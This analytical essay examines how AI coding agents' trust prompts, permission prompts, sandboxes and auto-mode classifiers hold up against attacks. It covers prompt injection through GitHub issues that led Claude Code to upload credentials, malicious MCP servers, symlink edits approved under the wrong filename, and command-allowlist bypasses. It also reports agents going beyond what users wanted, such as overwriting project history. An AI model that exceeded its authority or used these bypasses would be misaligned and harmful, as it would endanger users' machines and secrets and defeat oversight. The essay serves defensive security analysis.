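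The remaining option keeps Pi on the computer and isolates only its built-in tools. This protects the computer from what those tools do, but not from Pi itself or its other extensions. If one of the calendar program's tests tried to write to the home folder, it would reach only the isolated environment. But once the user had trusted the project, an extension from the stranger's repository would still run directly on the computer.

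Pi's project trust is a narrower control. It stops a folder from silently loading extensions, MCP servers and most settings. Its developers list two gaps. Pi reads one setting, the location of its session files, before the user decides whether to trust the folder, and it loads instruction files even if the user declines. Both would break Anthropic's rule that nothing in a folder takes effect before the user accepts. Pi's developers made no such promise, so they document the gaps as limits of the feature.

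They apply the same reasoning to vulnerability reports. Prompt injection, the lack of a built-in sandbox and the behaviour of user-installed extensions are generally out of scope. A report has to show that someone bypassed a privilege boundary or gained "access that the local user did not already have".

Some flaws still count as vulnerabilities under this test. OSV's *CVE-2026-54328* describes a flaw in how Pi stored temporary extensions, which could let one user of a shared Linux machine run code as another. The developers fixed it in version 0.78.1. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Earendil-Works/Pi-Coding-Agent package* also lists a flaw that could expose stored keys for model providers, mainly when the folder holding them was not private to the user's account. In both cases, the operating system's separation between users should have protected the victim.

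### The trust prompt that Pi added in 2026

*Zero-Click RCE in pi-mono via Auto-Loaded Extensions*, a report from April 2026, raised a harder case for this test. Pi automatically loaded extensions from the repository where it was started, so a stranger's code could run when a user started Pi in the stranger's repository. The user still had to start Pi in that folder, so "zero-click" was an overstatement.

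The CVE record came from VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, and not from Pi's developers. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-5556* (2026), VulDB reserved the number on 4 April and published the record the next day. The text reproduced in *CVE-2026-5556* (2026) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, states that the vendor never answered an early warning about the flaw. Zechner had written four months earlier that Pi had no safety rails, so he may have seen nothing to answer. But a user who read only the record would have learned that Pi had an unrepaired code-injection flaw, and nothing about the design behind it.

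On 25 May the developers received another report of the same kind and this time acted on it, according to the timeline in their advisory, which the security company Corgea reproduces in *Pi loads project-local extensions without approval*. They added project trust to the code on 5 June. On 8 June they released it in version 0.79.0, finished documenting their security model and published the advisory, which credits four reporters. Pi now asks before it loads a project's extensions and most of its settings. When nobody is present during a run, Pi ignores them unless the user has decided otherwise beforehand.

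The flaw later received a second CVE number. NVD's *CVE-2026-54325 Detail* (2026), published on 23 June, lists GitHub as its source and covers every version before 0.79.0, including those in the April record. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54325* (2026) lists a severity score of 4.4, compared with 6.3 in VulDB's record.

In the advisory, the developers call the trust prompt a "defense-in-depth and user-safety improvement" and write that the upgrade "does not change Pi's security model". They still advise users to run Pi only in repositories they trust, or to isolate it.

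Critics could fairly answer that the developers have conceded more than this in practice. The stranger's extension ran with the user's permissions, so it gained no access that the user lacked. Pi's developers could have closed the report under the test they now apply. Instead they published a security advisory with affected versions and a fix, as Anthropic had done for a very similar flaw in Claude Code. The advisory even refers to a "project trust boundary".

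Pi's developers have a consistent defence, which is that a maker can improve a safeguard, and use a CVE record to tell people to upgrade, without promising that the safeguard will hold. But they went further than their model required. Microsoft draws the same distinction for Windows, and it doesn't normally issue a security update when someone finds only a way round defence in depth.

The advisory acknowledges that users lacked "a convenient way to make a trust decision". This matters because Pi's model makes the user responsible for judging repositories, but the old version started a stranger's program without giving the user a chance to do so. The advisory does not accept that the user's trust decision limits what the agent does afterwards. The developers are right about this, because someone who trusts a project and then runs Pi directly has no more protection than before.

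It is less clear whether the developers would treat a bypass of the new prompt as a vulnerability. Their documentation implies that they would not, while the June advisory suggests that they might. The advisory also lists "instructions" among the things that Pi holds back until the user decides, but the current documentation says that instruction files load whatever the user decides. Either the behaviour has since changed or the advisory referred to different files. An explicit promise about the prompt would settle such questions, but it would also make the prompt a security boundary.

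### OpenClaw and its advisories

OpenClaw takes a similar position. It is an open-source assistant that runs commands on a computer and takes requests through chat services such as Telegram and Slack. A central program, the gateway, decides who may connect and passes on their requests. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one trusted operator per gateway, or one team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority, so people who do not trust each other need separate gateways and ideally separate machines.

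By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without approval. Its developers call this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", and describe command approvals as guardrails for the operator's intentions. In a longer version of the policy from May 2026, they add that sandboxing is optional and that prompt injection "is not solved". They therefore close reports that consist only of prompt injection, unless the reporter shows that the injection got past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. They expect most failures to be mundane cases in which someone messages the assistant and it does what they ask.

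This policy excludes a great deal, yet the project still has a long list of vulnerabilities. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the project's advisories by where the flaw was and compares the 190 on file in February 2026 with the 470 on file by 15 April.

| Where the flaw lay | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gateway, including its checks on who may connect | 40 | 121 |
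| Chat connections, including checks on who sent a message | 35 | 119 |
| Rules about which commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| The step that turns the model's request into an action | 40 | 69 |
| Container | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| Text that reaches the model | 5 | 11 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

Only five of the 190 advisories concerned text that reaches the model, the category in which the study places prompt injection. Far more were about people gaining access they should not have had. In 13 advisories on the chat connections, OpenClaw recognised approved senders by a name that other people could adopt. This breaks the policy's first promise, that the operator decides who can talk to the assistant.

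The 46 advisories on command rules fit the policy less neatly, since OpenClaw's developers describe approvals as guardrails and leave them off by default. The likely explanation is that an operator who turns on such a rule is entitled to have it work. If so, OpenClaw's position is broader than Pi's, because it treats some of the harness's own checks as boundaries, as well as the operating system's. Only 17 of the 190 advisories concern containers.

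These counts are limited evidence because they cover only published advisories, not the reports that OpenClaw turned away. The study also classifies each flaw by its location, so other rows may include flaws that an attacker could reach through prompt injection. Some of the advisories may predate the current wording of the policy.

Individual advisories show more clearly what the developers count as a vulnerability. One concerned a chat command that let someone with ordinary write permission change the list of approved senders, a task reserved for administrators. The text on GitLab describes the flaw as "a missing check on an existing [boundary]" rather than a suggestion for hardening the product.

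Another advisory dealt with prompt injection directly. OpenClaw lets the model change some of its own settings, and a guard is supposed to stop it from changing sensitive ones. The guard's list of protected settings was out of date, so a manipulated model could make lasting changes to settings that controlled commands, credentials and the network. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the developers rated the severity high because the model "is not a trusted principal" and the guard was an explicit boundary between model and operator. In version 2026.4.23, they replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones.

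### Whether prompt injection alone is a vulnerability

The argument for not counting prompt injection by itself as a vulnerability is that a maker cannot reliably fix it. Suppose a researcher writes a code comment that causes an agent to delete a test file. The maker can train the model to resist that comment, but the next researcher will word it differently. Other agents that use similar models probably have the same weakness, so a CVE record for one product would not identify a flaw specific to that product or a version that is free of it. On this view, it makes more sense to assume that somebody will eventually manipulate the model, and to limit what it can reach when that happens.

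Britain's National Cyber Security Centre officially supports this approach in David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. It advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to rely mainly on safeguards that do not depend on a language model. It adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

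But David C also calls prompt injection a "class of vulnerability", so the statement supports makers who choose containment but not the claim that nothing is wrong with the product. The advice is also for the people who build these systems. Pi's developers agree that someone must contain the agent, but they leave that to the user, as OpenClaw's developers largely do.

The most workable distinction is the one in OpenClaw's settings advisory. If injected text makes the model misuse authority that the user gave it, and no control was supposed to stop it, the product has a known weakness that a new report does little to clarify. If the text gets the model past a control that the maker promised to enforce, the flaw is the failed control, which the maker can repair, and prompt injection is only the attacker's way of reaching it.

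Under this view, the fewer controls a maker promises, the fewer vulnerabilities its product can have. An agent with no approval rules can't have a flaw that bypasses them, so a short list of advisories may mean only that the maker promised very little. Anyone comparing two agents by their CVE records would first need to know what each maker had promised.

### Agents without isolation

The main objection to this view is that most people who use coding agents do not isolate them. If isolation is the only boundary, these people have no boundary between the agent and everything else their account can reach. The problem is worse if, as Zechner claims, everybody turns off the prompts, because they have then given up one protection without necessarily adopting the other. Zechner offers no figures, but users' incentives also favor running agents without these protections. *I'm waiting for Claude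 to rm rf my computer* argues that users want an agent that is autonomous, easy to set up and secure, but in practice can have only two of the three. Running an agent on one's own machine is easy, while an isolated service might take a month to build.

The user's account is often a poor limit on what an agent can do. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* notes that a machine used by its software operations staff usually holds cloud credentials, access keys and routes into live systems. All of these belong to the user, so by Pi's test an agent that misused them would gain nothing new.

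Defenders of the view can reply that prompts would not give these people a boundary either. Telling them so is at least honest, and might make them more careful than a reassuring dialog would. This is a good reason not to advertise prompts as protection, but not to leave them out. Pi's own trust prompt stops a stranger's extension from starting if the user declines, even if the user has never set up a container.

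A better reply is that makers can supply the isolation themselves. Zed now sandboxes its built-in agent's terminal and web-fetching tools by default, and the default rules block writes outside the project and network requests. Organisations can also prepare an environment for everyone who works on a project. Catalyst Cooperative's *Agent Sandbox* provides a container in which agents have every permission. Catalyst says that "the container is the security boundary" and that the worst outcome is a broken container, which a developer can easily rebuild. That is too optimistic, because the container shares the repository with the host, so an agent's changes appear on the host immediately.

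Isolation also leaves Zechner's original problem partly unsolved. An agent in a container with network access can still send out whatever the container holds, including the source code it is working on. The container limits how much a thief can get, but that may not be enough for a company whose code is its main secret. Blocking the network would prevent the theft, but would also stop the agent from downloading libraries or reading documentation.

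Tools are still changing in response. Willison (2026) has been working with the research lab Prime Radiant on external sandboxes, which run the agent's code in a dedicated environment. Zed lets its agent request extra access for a particular task, and shows the user which privileges the agent wants and why. Zed warns that its sandbox may contain bugs, and that the sandbox cannot help a user who grants too much access. If the agent asks to write to the whole home folder and the user agrees, the sandbox will allow it. Even with isolation on by default, the protection therefore depends on whether users understand what they are granting.

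## The view that approval counts only if the user knew what was approved

On this view, a user who clicks "yes" takes responsibility for what follows only if the prompt described it truthfully. Two security companies argued this in 2026. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* concerns trust prompts that leave out something important, and Wiz's *GhostApproval* concerns permission prompts that named the wrong file.

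Neither company wants makers to stop using prompts. A maker may leave a decision to the user, as Anthropic does with its trust prompt, but it must then give the user the facts on which the decision depends.

### TrustFall

On 7 May 2026 Adversa AI published its tests of four command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In each, an MCP server from a stranger's repository could start as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt, without the model proposing anything first. The server ran outside any sandbox with the full permissions of the user's account.

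Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model because the server started after the user had trusted the folder. Under Anthropic's general rule, trusting a folder means trusting its whole project configuration. Adversa AI doesn't dispute the rule, writing that Anthropic's boundary "is theirs to define", but it objects that users could not tell from the prompt what they were agreeing to.

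| Agent | Does the trust prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

The prompts differed a lot, although the underlying exposure was the same. Gemini CLI showed users which servers were about to start, while Copilot CLI only asked about the folder. In all four, pressing Enter was enough to accept.

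Claude Code's prompt was more informative before version 2.1, when it included a warning that the project's server definitions could run code, and users could trust the folder while leaving the servers off. The newer prompt reads "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and adds that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". Adversa AI objects that this understates the permission. An MCP server can reach any file the user's account can, including passwords and other projects, so "here" misleads users who take it to mean the project folder.

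Anthropic's conduct supports the complaint. In August 2025 the company strengthened the prompt's wording after the report about hooks, even though that report concerned users who had accepted the prompt. By May 2026 it had dropped the warning about servers and was treating acceptance of the prompt as sufficient approval.

Adversa AI also finds the prompts inconsistent. If a repository contains a setting meant to turn off Claude Code's permission prompts, Claude Code shows a separate red warning with "No, exit" as the default answer. It shows no warning for settings that let a repository approve its own MCP servers in advance. Adversa AI considers these settings more dangerous because a server starts by itself, while the model must still choose to run a harmful command when permission prompts are off. Anthropic replied that the two kinds of setting operate on different surfaces. In its view,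 the red warning is defence in depth on one surface, and the lack of one on the other does not mean that a boundary is missing there.

That is a fair answer about boundaries, but a much weaker answer to the complaint about disclosure. A user who has seen the red warning will reasonably assume that Claude Code warns about the most dangerous settings, and will take the lack of a warning about servers as reassurance.

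Amazon Web Services (AWS) reached a different conclusion about a similar flaw in its coding agent, Amazon Q Developer. Its security bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) covers two flaws, the first of which allowed commands in a project's configuration to run automatically when someone opened the project. According to the bulletin, the user had to trust the workspace when prompted, a condition that would have put the flaw outside Anthropic's threat model. AWS nevertheless called it "improper trust boundary enforcement", published a CVE record and fixed it. AWS doesn't say whether its prompt had informed users properly, so the bulletin doesn't endorse Adversa AI's argument. But it shows that a maker can ask users to trust a folder and still accept that their approval didn't cover everything in it.

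A more detailed prompt wouldn't always expose an attack. Gemini CLI listed servers by name, and a malicious server can have an ordinary name. But users can benefit from knowing that a server exists even if they can't tell that it's malicious. The developer in the calendar example didn't need the documentation server, and could have left it off in the older Claude Code prompt without judging whether it was safe.

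### GhostApproval

In July 2026 Wiz reported a more serious failure to inform users, in which the approval prompt was wrong rather than vague. It tested six coding agents on a project containing a symbolic link, which looks like an ordinary file but points to another location. The agent appeared to edit a file in the project but changed a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. Wiz showed that an attacker could use this to gain lasting access to the machine.

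Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity asked the user first, but each showed the name of the harmless-looking project file. Claude Code's model had identified the file in its reasoning as a link to a settings file, but the harness left that out of the approval prompt. The other three agents changed the file without waiting for approval. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf then offered the user a way to reverse the edit, while Augment did not ask at all.

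| Agent | What the user saw | Vendor's answer by 8 July 2026 | Severity and CVE record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button after the edit | Fixed on 27 May | High; CVE-2026-12958 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt naming the project file | Fixed on 22 May | Critical; Google was considering a CVE record |
| Cursor | A proposed edit naming the project file | Fixed in version 3.0; record published on 5 June | Critical; CVE-2026-50549 |
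| Claude Code | A prompt naming the project file | Rejected as outside the threat model | Disputed; none |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged in February, then no update | Critical; none |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the edit | Acknowledged on 23 June, then no update | Critical; none |

Most of the severity ratings come from Wiz. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) gives the Amazon flaw a score of 8.5 under the newest version of CVSS and 7.8 under an older one.

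Anthropic received the report on 14 February and closed it the next day as "Informative". It replied that the user had confirmed trust in the directory before the session began and had then explicitly confirmed a permission prompt during the session. It concluded that a malicious link in a trusted directory "falls outside of the Claude Code threat model".

Wiz calls this position coherent but argues that informed consent requires accurate information. If the prompt names one file and the edit changes another, the consent is "formally present but substantively empty". Wiz does not claim to have settled whether a tool should protect users from deceptive projects or leave users to recognise them. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, also presents this as a design question the industry has yet to answer.

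Wiz points out that Google, AWS and Cursor treated the behaviour as a vulnerability. This supports the view less than it seems to, because Amazon's agent wrote to the file before the user had approved anything, so AWS did not have to decide whether a misinformed approval counts. Its bulletin describes a missing check on where the link led, not the wording of a prompt. Augment and Windsurf never gave a substantive answer. Google and Cursor treated an edit that the user approved under the wrong name as a vulnerability, while Anthropic did not. Google also owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes.

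The argument for this view supports it better than the number of people who hold it does. Anthropic relied on two approvals, the trust decision and the permission prompt. If the trust decision were enough, Anthropic would have had no reason to mention the permission prompt. If the prompt adds anything, it can only be the user's agreement to a particular edit, and the user had agreed to a different one. Even a user who read every word of the prompt and refused anything suspicious would have approved it.

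Anthropic could argue that the user's decision to trust the folder is enough by itself. If the user is about to run a stranger's tests, the stranger hardly needs a misleading link, because the tests can do the same damage. But that argument goes too far, because it would make every permission prompt in a trusted folder irrelevant to security. Dias's reason for leaving the decision to the user also fails, because software can determine where a link leads and the person looking at the prompt cannot.

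### The warning that had already shipped

Wiz noticed that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 onwards followed such links to their destination and warned the user before writing to sensitive files. It asked Anthropic whether its report had led to the change, and got a reply declining to comment. On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic said that its system for sorting reports had sent that reply automatically. It also said that it had released the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, after an internal review and nine days before Wiz's report.

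This explains why Anthropic would not credit Wiz with the change. But Wiz's results list Claude Code version 2.1.42, which, judging by its number, came after the version with the warning. Neither company explains the discrepancy. The warning may have covered only certain files, or only one form of the product.

In November, 송 (2026) reported in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, on the Korean news site Wikitree, that the approval window in Claude Code's VS Code extension still hid a symbolic link's real destination. The researcher who found the problem said that Anthropic had strengthened only the command-line version, and that version 2.1.322 of the extension was still affected. Anthropic again closed the researcher's report as informative.

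In the Forkast article *GhostApproval*, Callahan (2026) argues that the early warning undermines Anthropic's rejection, because the company had recognised the risk internally while dismissing it in public. That doesn't follow, since a warning, like Pi's trust prompt, can be an improvement without being a promise. The warning does suggest that Anthropic agreed with Wiz that a user ought to know where an edit will land.

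Callahan also appears to be mistaken in stating that Anthropic's part of GhostApproval received the number CVE-2026-39861 and a fix in version 2.1.64. The CVE record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), describes a sandbox escape in Claude Code that wrote to a file without prompting the user, whereas GhostApproval concerns a prompt that the user did see. Wiz's *CVE-2026-39861* credits the discovery to the researcher philts, who reported it through HackerOne, and does not connect it with GhostApproval. Wiz also lists no CVE number for Anthropic in its GhostApproval results. Both flaws involve symbolic links, which probably explains the confusion.

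Anthropic published a record for a flaw involving an edit that nobody had approved. It maintained its rejection of GhostApproval, in which a user had approved an edit under the wrong name. Confusing the two flaws would make it seem that Anthropic rejected GhostApproval and later conceded.

### The advisories of October 2026

Users also approve actions in advance, by allowing certain commands to run without a prompt. The harness then has to recognise those commands, and its check can be as wrong about what will happen as a person reading a prompt. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) covers five advisories published between 13 and 16 October and reports that in all of them the agent checked something other than what eventually ran.

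| Product | What went wrong | CVE record and severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | A hidden command passed a check meant for harmless ones | CVE-2026-109429; 8.8 | Version 2.25.4, 12 September |
| Roo Code | The check mistook a forbidden command for a permitted one | CVE-2026-110202; 8.8 | None, as the project had ended in May |
| JetBrains Junie CLI | An untrusted project could run code through its MCP configuration | CVE-2026-111091; 7.8 | Version 26.8.3 |
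| Z.ai ZCode | The agent connected to a project's MCP servers without asking | CVE-2026-88755; 7.8 | Unclear |
| Claude Agent SDK for Python | Unchecked input could get round the permissions of an application built with it | CVE-2026-96620; critical | Version 0.2.121, 17 July |

Only Mistral Vibe and Roo Code strictly fit that description. KIberblick itself says Junie CLI and ZCode had no approval step to bypass, so they belong with the failures to ask before trusting. The flaw in Anthropic's development kit affected only applications that accepted a session identifier from an outsider.

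Mistral Vibe is the critics' clearest precedent. Its harness interpreted a command differently from the shell, the program that executes commands, so a second command ran along with the harmless one the user had allowed. Mistral fixed the flaw, and the advisory followed a month later. The Roo Code record is weaker evidence of how makers classify such mismatches, because it relies on the finder's account and appeared five months after the project had closed.

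Like the user in GhostApproval, the user in the Mistral case had authorised one action and got another. A maker could argue that the cases differ because it promises to enforce its own list of permitted commands, whereas a permission prompt leaves the judgement to a person. OpenClaw's advisories on command rules seem to rely on a similar distinction. But the person's judgement depends on the text in the prompt, which the maker controls as fully as it controls the list.

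### What an approval rate shows

If people approve whatever appears, a better prompt might not lead to the better decision that the critics assume. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the usual source for the approval rate, reports that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. The figure had risen to 97 percent by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

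Neither number shows by itself that users have stopped paying attention. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a reviewer who reads everything and refuses only the harmful request will approve 99 percent, while one who never looks will approve 100 percent. Both rates are higher than the one Anthropic measured, because people also refuse harmless requests, for instance when they dislike the agent's approach. To judge attention, one needs to know how many of the harmful requests users refused, which can't be determined from an overall approval rate.

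Anthropic concedes that most approval prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Its comparison with plans is somewhat more informative, because users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents and so are clearly willing to refuse. But people have opinions about how a job should be done, and sending back a plan is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them only that it was a coding study. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent among people who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

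Earlier research on warnings would predict the decline over a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites studies of browser warnings and security dialogs in which repeated exposure reduced attention. It also cites findings that the way a warning is presented affects how people respond. In the case of TrustFall, a dialog that names the servers might get more careful answers than a generic one, but probably not if it appears dozens of times a day.

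There are reasons to be cautious about the 13.6 percent figure. The testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk, and a developer looking after a live database may well read more closely. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual or keen to finish. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces these prompts. But even if users were several times more attentive in ordinary work than the testers were, they would still miss many dangerous commands.

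Developers' own accounts suggest the same. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 users on whether people who review an agent's code carefully are equally careful about its actions. According to CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), which summarises the survey, 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. These self-reports do not measure harm, but they suggest that the problem isn't general carelessness, since the same people were reading the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users automatically approved actions more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them may have replaced one form of supervision with another.

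Many users no longer answer individual prompts. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules permitted almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. These users accepted a general risk, but they cannot have known about the particular command that later causes trouble.

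This evidence is a problem for both sides. Testers in the controlled study could read the dangerous command, and most approved it anyway. An accurate prompt in GhostApproval would therefore have protected only some users, perhaps a minority. The evidence is a bigger problem for Anthropic's answer to Wiz, because in February the company treated a click on a permission prompt as the user's considered decision, but in August it published data suggesting that such clicks are often a reflex.

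The critics' view is most defensible if it requires only that prompts be accurate, not that users pay attention to them. Nobody can establish afterwards whether a user read a prompt, and a maker cannot promise that users will. But a researcher can test whether the prompt named the file that the edit changed, and a maker can fix it if it didn't. TrustFall is harder to judge by this standard because the prompt in that case was incomplete, and people can disagree about how much it should have included.

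### How often automatic approval is wrong

Anthropic has responded to inattentive users by asking them for approval less often. In auto mode, a model called a classifier reviews the agent's actions, except for reading files and editing files inside the project. A quick first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one then reconsiders those actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

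When Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by agents used by its own employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The last test is the most realistic, but it included only about nine misses, so the true rate could easily be half as high or well above a quarter.

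In most of these misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic describes the classifier as finding "approval-shaped evidence" without checking whether the approval extended to the consequences. Wiz makes much the same criticism of Anthropic's response to GhostApproval.

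In the study with paid testers, auto mode did far better than people. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so adding a human reviewer behind the classifier would have caught very little more in that setting. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but points to the 11 percent it would have let through.

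Anthropic's other evidence is less conclusive. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and found that 6.3 percent of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. In a separate test by the firm Trajectory Labs, all 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode failed. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against the latest models with no permission checks, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves rather than to auto mode.

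Harder cases produce much worse results. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples designed to defeat it, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of 128 ambiguous scenarios, typical of work on live systems, in which auto mode failed to stop 81 percent of the actions it should have blocked. Some of these actions were file edits that never reached the classifier. Because the scenarios were ambiguous by design, the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, but what a user has agreed to matters particularly when instructions are unclear.

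Anthropic calls automatic approval a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who examine every action carefully. The controlled study suggests that few users are that careful. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

Auto mode also changes the argument about responsibility. If the classifier wrongly allows a harmful action, no prompt has misled the user, but the user hasn't approved the action either. Anthropic can still point out that the user trusted the folder and, in some cases, chose auto mode, but it can no longer say that the user confirmed the action. It comes closest to a promise when it says the classifier "is designed to never approve" certain actions, including sending code or secrets to outsiders. For all other actions,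 it gives error rates and says that a system based on classification reduces risk without eliminating it.

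## Where no person is present to give consent

An automated build is a series of steps that a code-hosting service runs when something happens in a project, such as a contributor proposing a change. On GitHub, a project lists these steps in a workflow file, and GitHub usually runs them on a temporary machine. Many projects now include a coding agent among the steps to review proposed changes or sort issues, GitHub's term for bug reports and questions.

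Automated builds are the hardest case for any view that rests on consent, because nobody is there to see a prompt. It therefore makes no difference whether the prompt would have been accurate. On most public projects, anyone with an account can open an issue, and the agent may read it within seconds. The agent holds credentials, including the key used to bill model usage and often a token that lets it change the project. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that Claude Code's integration with GitHub could expose a build's secrets when the agent processed text from strangers.

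In the disputes over the stranger's branch, TrustFall and GhostApproval, Anthropic could at least reply that a user had agreed to something. In a build, the nearest thing to consent is the workflow file, which somebody may have written months before the stranger's text existed. The maintainer in Immersive Labs' example also gave permission too early, but chose to look at the stranger's branch, whereas in a build the stranger's own action can start the run.

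Builds are also a problem for the isolation view. A temporary machine isolates the agent reasonably well, since it holds none of a developer's personal files and the service deletes it afterwards, but the credentials are on the same machine as the agent. Wysopal's *Who Authorized That Tool Call?* describes an internal test at the games company Roblox in which a hidden instruction in a GitHub issue caused Claude Code to upload credentials to a public repository. Roblox's monitoring software recorded only an ordinary program making an ordinary network request. The company responded with sandboxes and with network controls that could cut off access to its live systems.

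### What agents do when nobody can answer

A harness that cannot ask about trust can proceed as if the user had agreed, or as if the user had refused.

| Agent | What it does about project trust in a headless run |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Shows no trust prompt and carries on |
| Gemini CLI before version 0.39.1 | Trusted the folder automatically |
| Gemini CLI from version 0.39.1 | Ignores the project's settings until someone has declared the folder trusted |
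| Pi | Skips most project configuration unless someone has decided otherwise |

Pi lets the user decide beforehand by giving an answer when starting the run, saving one for the folder, or setting a general default. An extension can also answer on the user's behalf.

OpenAI's Codex relies more on limiting what a command can do. Adversa AI's *OpenAI Codex Agent Security Risks* describes Codex as running commands in an operating-system sandbox, with network access off by default, but automatically loading a repository's instructions and MCP server definitions. A stranger's text can therefore reach the model easily, and the sandbox has to contain any harm that results.

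Refusing by default is safer, but the problems it causes may go unnoticed. A build that depends on the project's settings will run without them, and an agent that reviews code without its team's configuration might produce worse reviews for weeks before anyone investigates.

Pi's default refusal stops a stranger's extension from starting by itself, but text in a stranger's issue can still lead the model to do something harmful. A headless run therefore needs a rule about which commands the agent may run as well as a rule about trust, and in Gemini CLI both rules were faulty.

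### The Gemini CLI case

Google had some warning, because Rein Daelman of the security company Aikido had already described how strangers' text could take over agents in automated builds, including Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Codex. Daelman counted at least five Fortune 500 companies with the weakness in *PromptPwnd*. Google's own Gemini CLI repository also had the weakness, and Google fixed it there.

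Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security then separately reported deeper flaws through Google's bug bounty. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how the company's researchers, starting with text in a public issue, obtained editor rights over a Google Cloud project.

Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI on 24 April 2026 with the maximum severity score of 10.0. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which carries the text, describes two faults. One is that in headless runs, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded that folder's settings, so a malicious proposed change could run code on the build machine.

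The other fault was in a mode where Gemini CLI approves every action itself. Workflow authors could supply a list of permitted commands, and Google recommended a strict list for workflows that sort strangers' issues. But in this mode the harness ignored the details of the list. Permission to run one harmless command became permission to run any command, so even an author who followed Google's advice could have had no protection.

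The broken list is clearly a vulnerability under either of the main views, because Google had recommended it for this exact purpose and it did not work. The automatic trust is harder to classify because the software worked as designed. Google's advisory accordingly calls the old behaviour "potentially risky" and presents the update as hardening, a term makers often use when they don't think they have broken a promise. Yet Google gave both faults a single score, the highest available, and accepted that its new rule would disrupt existing builds.

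Under that rule, someone must explicitly trust a folder before Gemini CLI processes its configuration, in headless runs as well as interactive ones. According to the advisory, workflow authors whose builds handle only trusted contributions can declare the folder trusted, while those who accept strangers' contributions should follow Google's guidance on hardening the workflow before doing the same.

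Both groups therefore have the same line in their workflow files, and Gemini CLI cannot detect whether an author hardened the workflow before adding it. Some authors will presumably add the line just because their build stopped working, much like pressing Enter at a trust prompt. The change is still worthwhile because someone now has to record the decision in a file that colleagues can review. Previously, a project could trust every stranger's proposed change without anyone having considered it.

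Google Cloud, acting as the CNA, reserved CVE-2026-12537 on 17 June and published it on 24 June, two months after the fix. The CVE Program's entry, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), covers less than the advisory it links to. It leaves out the list of permitted commands. It describes how a file in the repository could run commands on the build machine before the sandbox had started, so isolation would have been little help against this flaw.

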